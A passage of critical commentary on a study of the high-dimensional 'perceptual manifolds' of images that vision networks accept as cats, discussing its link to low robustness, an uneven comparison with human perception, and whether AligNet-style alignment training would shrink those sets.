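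The correlation between high dimension and low robustness is partly expected, because the sampling method depends on how easily a network can be fooled. If a tiny change to random noise makes the network confidently classify it as a cat, sampling stops at once and the sample remains almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every direction. A robust network requires larger changes, which can give the samples more shared structure. High dimension and low robustness may therefore both measure the same weakness. To show that one causes the other, researchers would have to reduce the dimension directly and test whether robustness improves.

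The comparison with people is also uneven, because the networks' figure covers every image they accept as a cat, while the human figure covers only ordinary photographs of cats. People would still recognise a cat with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of images they accept must have far more dimensions than the set of photographs. People surely reject most of the noise images that networks accept, but the ratio of 3,060 to 10 exaggerates the difference.

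Salvatore and colleagues collected no similarity judgments, and "misalignment" here does not mean disagreement with such judgments. THINGS and AligNet triplets contain only photographs, so training on them does not directly teach a network to reject noise images that it classifies as cats with high confidence. Measuring an AligNet model's perceptual manifolds before and after fine-tuning would show whether alignment shrinks them anyway.
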